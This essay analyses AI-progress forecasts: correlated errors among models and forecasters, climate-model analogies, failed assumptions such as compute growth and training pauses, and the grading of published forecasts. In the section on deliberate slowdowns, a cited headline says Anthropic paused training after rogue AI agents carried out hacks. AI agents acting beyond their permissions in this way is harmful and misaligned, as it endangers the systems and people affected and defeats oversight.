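More capable models may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges on pairs of responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies were no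 more independent of each other than three of Google's models were, with error correlations of 0.42 and 0.40 respectively.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) had sixteen models interpret fictional psychotherapy cases. Their texts were as diverse as 1.69 completely different interpretations, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. Because the cases have no single right answer, these figures measure how similar the texts were, not how often the models were wrong together.

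Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five small models which of about 65,000 Linux packages involve cryptography, and calculated that the five were equivalent to 1.6 independent models. They based this on how often the models' votes agreed, whether or not the votes were right. Five models that were always right would share no errors, but this measure would count them as one because they would agree on every package. We can't use either figure as an estimate of r for an ensemble of forecasts.

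### Dependence among forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three language models forecast 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and the models' errors correlate partly because they share that outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. So 0.77 is not much evidence that the three models reason alike, and the comparison with human crowds may not be fair. Still, with errors this correlated, averaging the three forecasts removes little of the error.

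The US COVID-19 forecasts are more like forecasts of AI progress, since many groups predicted the same series from similar data. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports scores for 28 models and for the official ensemble that combined them. A score of 1 means the error was as large as it would be from repeating the latest figure, and lower scores are better. The median model scored 0.87, the best single model 0.67 and the ensemble 0.66.

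The ensemble was still worth having, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. But 28 models with independent errors should have done much better than 0.66. In Dudley and Eisenberg's example, 28 independent models each score 0.95. Their average would score about 0.18, because averaging divides the variance by 28 and therefore the error by √28. Dudley and Eisenberg calculate 0.03, which is too low, because they divide the error itself by 28.

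They also measured the correlation of the models' errors, which was about 0.60 overall and 0.91 within clusters when they sorted the models into four. At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and an average of models that each score 0.87 would score about 0.68, close to the ensemble's 0.66. The match could be partly luck, since the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the scores from forecasts of deaths.

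### Where AI forecasts share errors

Nobody seems to have measured r for published forecasts of AI progress, but it is probably high for several reasons, the most important being that so many of them use METR's data. METR's human task times may be systematically wrong by a factor of up to 2.3, and all of these forecasts of when AI will do a month of real work would share that error. A forecast of the next figure METR will publish would be unaffected, because the forecast and the outcome would contain the same error.

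Successive models from one laboratory cause a similar problem within a single trend line. Suppose a fit uses twenty models, four from each of five laboratories, and the departures from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 within each laboratory. For estimating the average height of the line, each group of four counts as 1.6 independent models, so the twenty count as eight. An analyst who treats all twenty as independent will make the confidence interval for that height too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. The two recent Anthropic models that dprkay took to be variants of public ones would be an extreme case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

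Indices that combine many benchmarks can overlap too. If two indices each average 30 equally noisy benchmarks and share 20 of them, their measurement errors have a correlation of two thirds. A forecast based on one index would then seem to confirm a forecast based on the other, even though both rely mostly on the same tests.

Forecasters also read each other's work. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this as a network in which experts see some of their colleagues' forecasts before they report their own. An expert's report then contains other people's errors, so averaging the reports counts those errors more than once. Several extrapolations from one group, such as those the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, have even more in common.

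Forecasters may also consult the same language models, but the evidence that this changes their forecasts is weak. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers language models would have produced, but no more than we would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out such an effect.

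### What climate scientists learned from family trees

Climate scientists faced the same problem when they realised how much their models had in common. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall they produced, without looking at who built them. Models from the same institution, models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model ended up close together.

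*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) repeated the exercise for a newer generation of models. Most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other groups' models, so the new models were not independent of the old ones or of each other. They also agreed better with observations than the old ones did. Similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether models have inherited the same mistake or have all come closer to the truth.

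Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, found that dependence had become more pronounced in the next generation, partly because some models contributed many more runs. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that even models with separate code wouldn't be fully independent, because research groups also share literature, data for checking their models, and ideas about how to represent physical processes. Forecasters of AI progress who write their own programs can have just as much in common if they have read the same papers and fitted the same horizons.

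### Four remedies

Analysts can respond to shared errors in several ways.

| Remedy | Procedure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per lineage | Average related members first, then average the groups | A defensible list of families |
| Weights by error correlation | Give less weight to members whose errors resemble those of others | Many past errors for the same members |
| Leaving out a whole family | Refit without one family and predict its results | Several families that cover similar periods |
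| Resampling by block | Draw whole families or test items at random, not single results | A fairly large number of blocks |

Suppose fifteen of the twenty ECI forecasts extend METR's trend and average 16 points, while the other five use unrelated methods and average 12. The simple mean is about 15. Giving the METR group one vote and each of the other five one vote lowers the mean to 12.7. But each of those five then counts as much as the fifteen METR-based forecasts combined, even if its author put little work into it.

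It is also hard to tell which models belong to the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Grouping members by how they behave, as Masson and Knutti did, would identify such a pair. But it would not help when errors are correlated across the whole ensemble. In Kohli's test, nine judges from seven families counted as only 2.2 independent judges, and merging the few from the same family could hardly have raised that number.

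Weights can reflect much finer distinctions. If two members have errors with a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent and equally accurate, the best weights are about 26%, 26% and 49%. These raise the effective number of members from 1.9 with equal weights to 2.1. The gain is small and depends on knowing the correlations. Twenty forecasters have 190 pairwise correlations. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of past cases needed to learn the best combination can grow exponentially with the number of forecasters. Dudley and Eisenberg warn that the correlations can also shift over time.

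The evidence on whether weighting works is mixed. Kohli found that two established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach if the judges' errors were independent. But one method weights judges only by their accuracy, and the other assumes that their errors are independent, so Kohli didn't test weights based on correlations. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for 15 language models to 160 past forecasting questions. The weighted forecasts beat the simple averages on 94 later questions, but forecasters of annual AI progress won't have 160 past questions to fit weights to for a very long time.

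Changing an ensemble's members can achieve more than changing their weights, but a larger effective number helps only if the new members are good enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

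One way to measure a member's contribution is to remove it, rebuild the best possible ensemble from the rest, and see how much the score falls. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, did this with five models on 113 Metaculus questions, using a scale on which always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only third in accuracy. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. These losses have no confidence intervals, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their sizes.

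When testing a trend line or scaling law, the analyst should leave out a whole family of models at once. Suppose each model's horizon departs from the trend by the sum of two amounts: one shared by all of a laboratory's models, with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and one specific to that model, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we use one model's departure to predict that of a sibling from the same laboratory, the typical error is 0.42 doublings. If the two models come from different laboratories, the typical error is 0.71. Leaving out one model at a time will therefore make a flexible curve look better than it is, because the curve can follow the siblings that remain. The leave-one-out scores that Moss used to compare curves for METR's data could have this flaw.

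When there are few model families, leaving one out discards a large share of the data. It can also remove the models that a claim is about. If Anthropic's recent models are the evidence for an acceleration, a fit without them can show whether other developers sped up too, but not whether Anthropic did.

Resampling by block leaves the estimate unchanged and corrects its uncertainty. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z of 2.03, which is significant at the 5% level, but the z fell to 1.52, which isn't significant, when each pair counted as a single observation. Hossain and colleagues repeated the comparison on many sets of 100 pairs, and for one type of question, 28% of the sets gave a significant result only when every vote counted separately. For a trend in AI capabilities, the blocks would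 be laboratories or model families. With five laboratories there are only 126 different samples to draw, so the interval would itself be unreliable.

Resampling blocks also can't reveal an error that all the blocks share. If METR's task times are wrong for every model, each resampled set of laboratories contains the same error, and the interval will be just as narrow as if the times were right. Leaving out families or giving each lineage one vote can't reveal it either, for the same reason. Finding such an error requires evidence that doesn't depend on METR's tasks, such as the success rates OpenAI reports for its own research work.

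## Forecasts whose assumptions were not met

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that developers will keep adding computing power and will train new models as fast as they can. If one of these assumptions fails, many forecasts can be wrong at once even though their formulas are sound. The forecasters will then blame the failed assumption, sometimes correctly.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from it, they also need assumptions, for instance about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can keep believing any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs. Philosophers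 call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

In the 19th century, Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a planet's unexpected motion by proposing an unknown planet, and he was right only the first time. Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers calculated from Newton's laws, and Le Verrier blamed their assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within about one degree of where he had calculated such a planet should be. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were logically possible, but only the first passed a test that was independent of the failed prediction it was meant to explain.

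### Old climate projections with the right inputs

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked this kind of excuse systematically in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. A climate projection combines a model's physics with an assumption about forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Forcing depends largely on future emissions, which climate modellers have no special ability to predict.

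They compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with later observations in two ways. One test compared the rates of warming over time. The other compared the warming per unit of forcing, using

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They calculated this quantity from each projection and from the observations, and called the two consistent if the 95% confidence interval for their difference included zero.

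Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time, and 14 were consistent after the correction for forcing. Five were consistent only with the correction, and one only without it. Uncertainty about past forcing makes the corrected test more lenient, but all five also came closer to the observations on a separate measure of skill.

The best-known of the five is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons. That error explains only a little more than half of the overestimate, because the model also produced about 21% more warming per unit of forcing than the central estimate from observations (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). Part of this remaining gap comes from comparing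 the model's air temperatures with records that use sea surface temperatures, and the rest is within the uncertainty.

The correction can also show that a forecast was right by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed warming over time but failed the second test. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the model warm too much for a given forcing. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors cancelled. Across all the projections, the average skill score was 0.69 with or without the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

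A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider still failed after the correction because its model was unusually insensitive to carbon dioxide. Hansen's low-emissions scenario also failed both tests, but for a different reason. Its forcing stopped rising around 2000, and the formula assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing, whereas real oceans take time to warm. The same model passed with Hansen's other two scenarios, so this failure is better evidence of the formula's limits than of a flaw in the model.

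Correcting a projection for the forcing that actually occurred tests its physics, but not whether it predicted the right temperature for a given year. Someone who used Hansen's middle scenario to prepare for the temperatures of 2017 prepared for too much warming, even if the physics was sound. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* plots a selection of old projections against both time and forcing, so readers can check the predicted temperatures and the physics separately.

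### What GPT-5 tested

In a dated forecast of AI progress, the scaling law corresponds to the climate model's physics, and the assumed compute corresponds to the forcing.

Many people expected OpenAI's GPT-5 to continue the pattern of previous GPT models, each of which was about 100 times as large as its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training GPT-5 instead took less compute than training its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

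OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. New methods of post-training, which teach a model to reason after pre-training, could roughly match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. Applying these methods to a larger model would have required more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for while competing with Anthropic and others.

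The assumption that OpenAI would keep increasing training compute a hundredfold per generation failed with GPT-5. Because GPT-5 wasn't trained with 10^27 FLOP, its performance doesn't show how well a model trained with that much compute would perform. OpenAI had changed its plans rather than tested that scale, so headlines that declared scaling dead were unjustified.

GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. With the old training methods, that should have made it worse, but it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. GPT-5's lower compute therefore doesn't excuse the old forecasts' errors, because the relationship between training compute and performance had changed, and putting in the actual compute makes the forecast too low.

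GPT-4.5 was a better test of pre-training, since it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend. This is only weak support for the law, because a trend among Meta's models may not apply to OpenAI's.

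Forecasters also need to specify which compute they mean. The figures above cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. It also reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who wrote only that "compute will keep growing" could later claim either that the assumption had held or that it had failed.

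### Late by date, on the line by compute

To re-score a forecast of time horizons, we need a formula that links them to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one from two assumptions. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If horizons and both kinds of compute have grown at steady rates, then

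growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

We can estimate c by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth. If compute growth then halves, horizon growth halves as well.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 1 hour and c is 1, close to the value Whitfill and colleagues found for OpenAI. A forecaster expects compute to quadruple every year and so predicts a horizon of 16 hours in two years. Compute actually only doubles every year, so the formula gives 4 hours for the compute developers used.

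| Measured horizon after two years | Compared with the dated forecast (16 hours) | Compared with the corrected forecast (4 hours) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | A quarter of the forecast | As forecast | The compute assumption explains the whole miss |
| 2 hours | An eighth of the forecast | Half the forecast | It explains two of the three missing doublings |
| 16 hours | As forecast | Four times the forecast | Two errors cancelled |

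In the first case, progress is a year late by date but exactly on the forecast line by compute. The forecaster had expected 4 hours after one year. In the second, the remaining gap is one doubling, which would still be just large enough to reject the formula at the 5% level if the forecaster had stated a standard error of half a doubling. The third case is the counterpart of Mitchell's climate projection, and anyone who re-scored only the forecasts that missed would overlook it.

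A forecast's assumption about compute growth can shift its predicted date by years. Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute follows OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

The formula needs testing too. The researchers checked it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but share algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, though horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't regard the evidence as decisive. The formula also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems are now speeding up research, as METR believes they are at Anthropic, horizons could grow faster than the formula predicts.

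### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August 2026 the group acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied the opposite and that its forecasters had differed on the question, and it said its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Any pause would break the August assumption, but deciding whether a pause breaks the November one requires a judgment about what counts as substantial.

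Developers paused some training in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

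These pauses could excuse a late arrival only if they slowed progress enough to account for it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a complete halt for two weeks would prevent 0.13 doublings and leave the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been. Progress would have to stop for 3.6 months to explain a horizon half as long as forecast.

A pause may delay research by more time than it lasts, because teams need time to rebuild their workflows, or by less, because researchers can use the idle chips for something else. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, and it published figures for the week that followed. The computing allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class work had therefore been about a quarter of the total, and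 the total fell by only about 2%.

If such restrictions last four weeks and progress is proportional to the computing used, the loss is about 17 days (59% of four weeks) counting only work on Astra, or less than a day counting work on all models equally. The actual loss is probably in between, since lessons from smaller models can carry over to larger ones. The figures come from OpenAI and leave out an earlier fall after 20 July, so a full estimate would need data from before that date.

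Permanent safeguards may delay AI progress more than a short pause would. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If monitoring added 20% to all of OpenAI's compute use, and the total compute budget didn't change, a sixth of that budget would go to monitoring. With compute growing fourfold a year, growth would make up for this in about seven weeks. The delay would stay at seven weeks however long the monitoring continued.

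An analyst could check such estimates by comparing developers that paused with those that didn't, before and after the pause. If a developer that paused fell behind its own trend while the others stayed on theirs, that would be evidence that the pause slowed it down. The comparison would be rough, because two leading developers paused at about the same time and release dates are irregular.

A slowdown can excuse a forecast only for predicting progress that was too fast. The speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model, and it happened despite the pauses. If the pauses slowed progress at all, the model's error was larger than it appeared.

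Forecasts can also help cause a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher so soon. If companies took their advice, the forecast would have helped make its own assumption false.

### Questions that became void

Sometimes the thing a forecast refers to disappears. A survey of forecasts for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median answer was a 40% chance. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the question resolved as "N/A".

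Voiding the question makes more sense than resolving it as "no", because the forecasters were estimating what OpenAI's tests would find, and once the category was removed there was no finding to compare with their answers. Voiding treats the question like a bet that is called off with all stakes returned, so the sceptic's wealth in the betting test described earlier would stay the same. Someone could still argue for "no" because OpenAI never raised the rating. That would give the median forecast a Brier penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for "yes".

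Voiding a question is fair only if the reason for voiding it is unrelated to its answer. Suppose forecasters give each of ten risk ratings a 40% chance of rising, and four would have risen. If developers drop two of those four categories to avoid reporting a high risk, only two of the remaining eight ratings rise, or 25%. The forecasters then seem to have exaggerated the risks, although their probabilities were right. Epoch AI's account gives no sign that OpenAI had such a motive, but organisers should still publish the number of void questions and the reason for each. They can also name a substitute in advance, such as a panel that applies the old definition if a company abandons it.

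### When to accept the excuse

I think an unmet assumption should excuse a forecast only if the forecaster stated the assumption beforehand, someone independently measured that it failed, and the forecast matches the outcome once corrected for that failure.

A forecast's assumptions have to be stated precisely enough for others to tell whether they were met. Hansen and colleagues published the climate forcing in their scenarios, so anyone could later compare it with the actual forcing. The assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" would be easier to check with a threshold, such as a 30% cut in a leading developer's training compute for three months. Without one, a forecaster could point to some pause in almost any year and say the assumption was not met.

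Evidence that an assumption was not met must be independent of the forecast's failure. A forecaster who infers from slow progress that companies must have held back is using that failure as evidence for the excuse. Hausfather and colleagues used separate estimates of climate forcing rather than inferring it from temperature. For AI, the evidence could come from chip deliveries, electricity use or audited records of training runs.

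A corrected forecast should replace every input that turned out to be wrong, even if that makes the fit worse, and leave the formula, its constants and the stated uncertainty unchanged. If compute grew more slowly than a forecaster assumed but algorithms improved faster, correcting only for compute would hide part of the error. If nobody can calculate a corrected forecast, it remains undecided whether the original failed, even if everyone agrees that its assumption was not met.

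## How published AI forecasts have been graded and revised

People who grade AI forecasts have usually made them too, and they have at most a few years of outcomes to check. Hausfather and colleagues, by contrast, graded climate projections that other people had published, some almost fifty years earlier. The grade of an AI forecast can also change a great deal depending on which outcomes the grader counts and how they average them.

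### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, in the survey whose question about persuasion became void. It analysed the results with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
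|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

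The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median SWE-Bench forecast missed by only 7 percentage points, but the score rose by 9 points instead of the expected 16. If scores follow an S-curve, comparing the odds of success makes more sense than comparing percentage points. On that scale, the SWE-Bench forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7 and the OSWorld forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, so the misses were about the same size. The OSWorld miss doubled when Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

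Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total in December was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss. The other half came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

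These medians can reveal a bias, but testing calibration would require a probability or an interval from each forecaster. Four of the five benchmark results were above the median. If the questions were independent, at least four of five results would land on the same side 38% of the time by chance. But Epoch AI finds that scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. With a correlation of 0.7, the five benchmarks would provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

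The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings did ask for probabilities. The median forecast was 60% for an increase in the cybersecurity rating, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the score is based on three decisions by one company, so it is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

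The survey also could not settle the larger dispute about when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for human-level AI.

### A hit rate without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

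We can't tell from this whether the authors were calibrated. They were if their average confidence was 48%. At an average confidence of 80%, they should have had about 55 hits, and at 20%, about 14. Their actual count is more than five standard errors from either number.

We also can't tell how much skill the predictions took. Someone who bet against every one of them would have been right 36 times out of 69, slightly more often than the forecasters were. The forecasters reply that a coin flip is the wrong standard because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, but then we need to know how unlikely other people thought the events were. Suppose the forecasters would have given each prediction a 48% chance. Their likelihood ratio against a rival who gave each one 20% would be more than 600,000, which is overwhelming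 evidence of skill, but against a rival who gave each one 45% it would be 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

Partial hits are another problem. The forecasters award one when a prediction had the right direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the wrong company did what they had predicted. The 2025 predictions include two hits and five partial hits. If each partial hit gets half credit, they score 45%, about the same as the 2018 predictions, but counting only full hits makes 2025 the worst year in the record. A proper scoring rule would treat each partial hit as an event that didn't happen.

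The authors also conclude from their predictions up to 2024 that they forecast the AI industry better than geopolitics. Seven of their ten industry predictions were full hits, compared with one of their four on geopolitics. Even if they were equally good at both, a gap at least this large in favour of industry would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

The record is otherwise unusually good. The authors don't edit their predictions after publication, and they publish a reason for every grade, so readers can regrade them. In 2023 they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They still count that prediction as a miss, although they say events later overtook it.

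### Cotra's early verdict on herself

Cotra's January forecast included a range with a probability, which the first two records mostly lacked. The range was 15 to 40 hours, with a median of 24. She abandoned the forecast within two months, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

To see whether 12 hours was surprising, we can work out where her median put the record in February. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in late November 2025. Reaching her median of 24 hours thirteen months later takes 2.3 doublings, and steady growth at that rate would have put the record at about 6.8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. The measured 12 hours is 0.8 doublings higher. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of 0.93 doublings, so the gap is less than one standard error, even before allowing for models' scatter around the trend.

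If we take the 12 hours at face value, Cotra was right to revise. Growth from there at the rate in her forecast would reach about 43 hours by the end of the year, just above her 80th percentile. If the excess was only measurement error, her median should have stayed at 24 hours. Treating half of the excess as real would have moved her median to about 32 hours.

Cotra also cited Opus 4.6's results on the 19 tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. These results weren't independent evidence, because METR had calculated the horizon from the same attempts. Her examples of AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler were independent, though she acknowledged that these tasks were unusually well specified. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone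 could measure it.

By late November, the longest reported horizon was GPT-6 Astra's, at about 40 hours, or one work week, on METR's new task suite. If that is still the record at the end of December, it will be at the 80th percentile of her January forecast. Her January median will have been 0.7 doublings too low, and her March guess at least 1.3 doublings too high. A stronger model could still change this, and the January forecast was about an older suite. But even a justified revision can turn out less accurate than the original forecast.

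The fair way to grade a forecaster who changes their mind is to score each forecast for the period in which they held it. Otherwise they could replace every forecast just before it came due. The word "again" in the title of Cotra's post suggests that she has repeatedly revised her forecasts upward. A forecaster who keeps doing that should start from a higher estimate next time. Still, she came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey.

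### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a single path without probabilities, so its authors needed a different kind of grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates how fast progress is moving compared with the scenario:

pace ratio = time the scenario allowed for reaching a level / time it took in fact

For instance, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace ratio is two divided by six, or about 0.33. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 2 means it is twice as fast as the scenario predicted.

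In February 2026, the project put the overall ratio for its quantitative predictions at about 0.65. The scenario had AI progress taking off during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August it had raised the ratio to about 0.75. Without the allowance for slower growth, that ratio would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

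The overall ratio depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 ratios was 0.75 and the median was 0.84. If the seven compute predictions averaged 1, the other eight averaged only 0.53. Rather than average all 15 together, the project averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. I think this was the better choice, because compute is an input to AI progress and the scenario's main claims are about capabilities. The choice also can't have been self-serving, since it gave the forecasters a lower grade.

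The individual results varied widely.

- **Software benchmark.** The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. This is only a fifth of the predicted rise.
- **Time horizons.** METR's 80% horizons had a ratio of 1.04 compared with a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 compared with the path it had published, which contained an error.
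- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annual rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Research speed-up.** AI was speeding up software research much less than predicted, mainly because the project now thought that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

For time horizons, 0.66 is the fairer grade of the forecast, because readers saw only the published path. The ratio of 1.04 is a grade of the model behind the forecast. The research speed-up is hard to grade for the same reason as the survey's revenue question, because the forecasters were wrong about where AI stood when they made the forecast.

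A single ratio can be misleading when results are this far apart. A ratio of 0.33 throughout would delay the start of the takeoff to the second half of 2030, while 1.04 would bring it forward to December 2026. Applying a ratio of 0.65 to the whole calendar makes sense only if the scenario had the right events in the right order and was wrong about their speed. In that case, different measures should give roughly the same ratio, but they differ widely.

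Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. It says the project's own estimate puts the research speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. It also puts the revenue of leading AI companies at 80% of the prediction, and one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since risen above that prediction.

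*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable. It found that almost everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that progress was one month behind. A one-month delay after five or six months means that progress ran at about 80% of the scenario's speed. This early in a scenario, the same small delay supports quite different forecasts. The takeoff would start in February 2027 if progress stayed one month behind, but in mid-2027 if it stayed at 80% of the scenario's speed.

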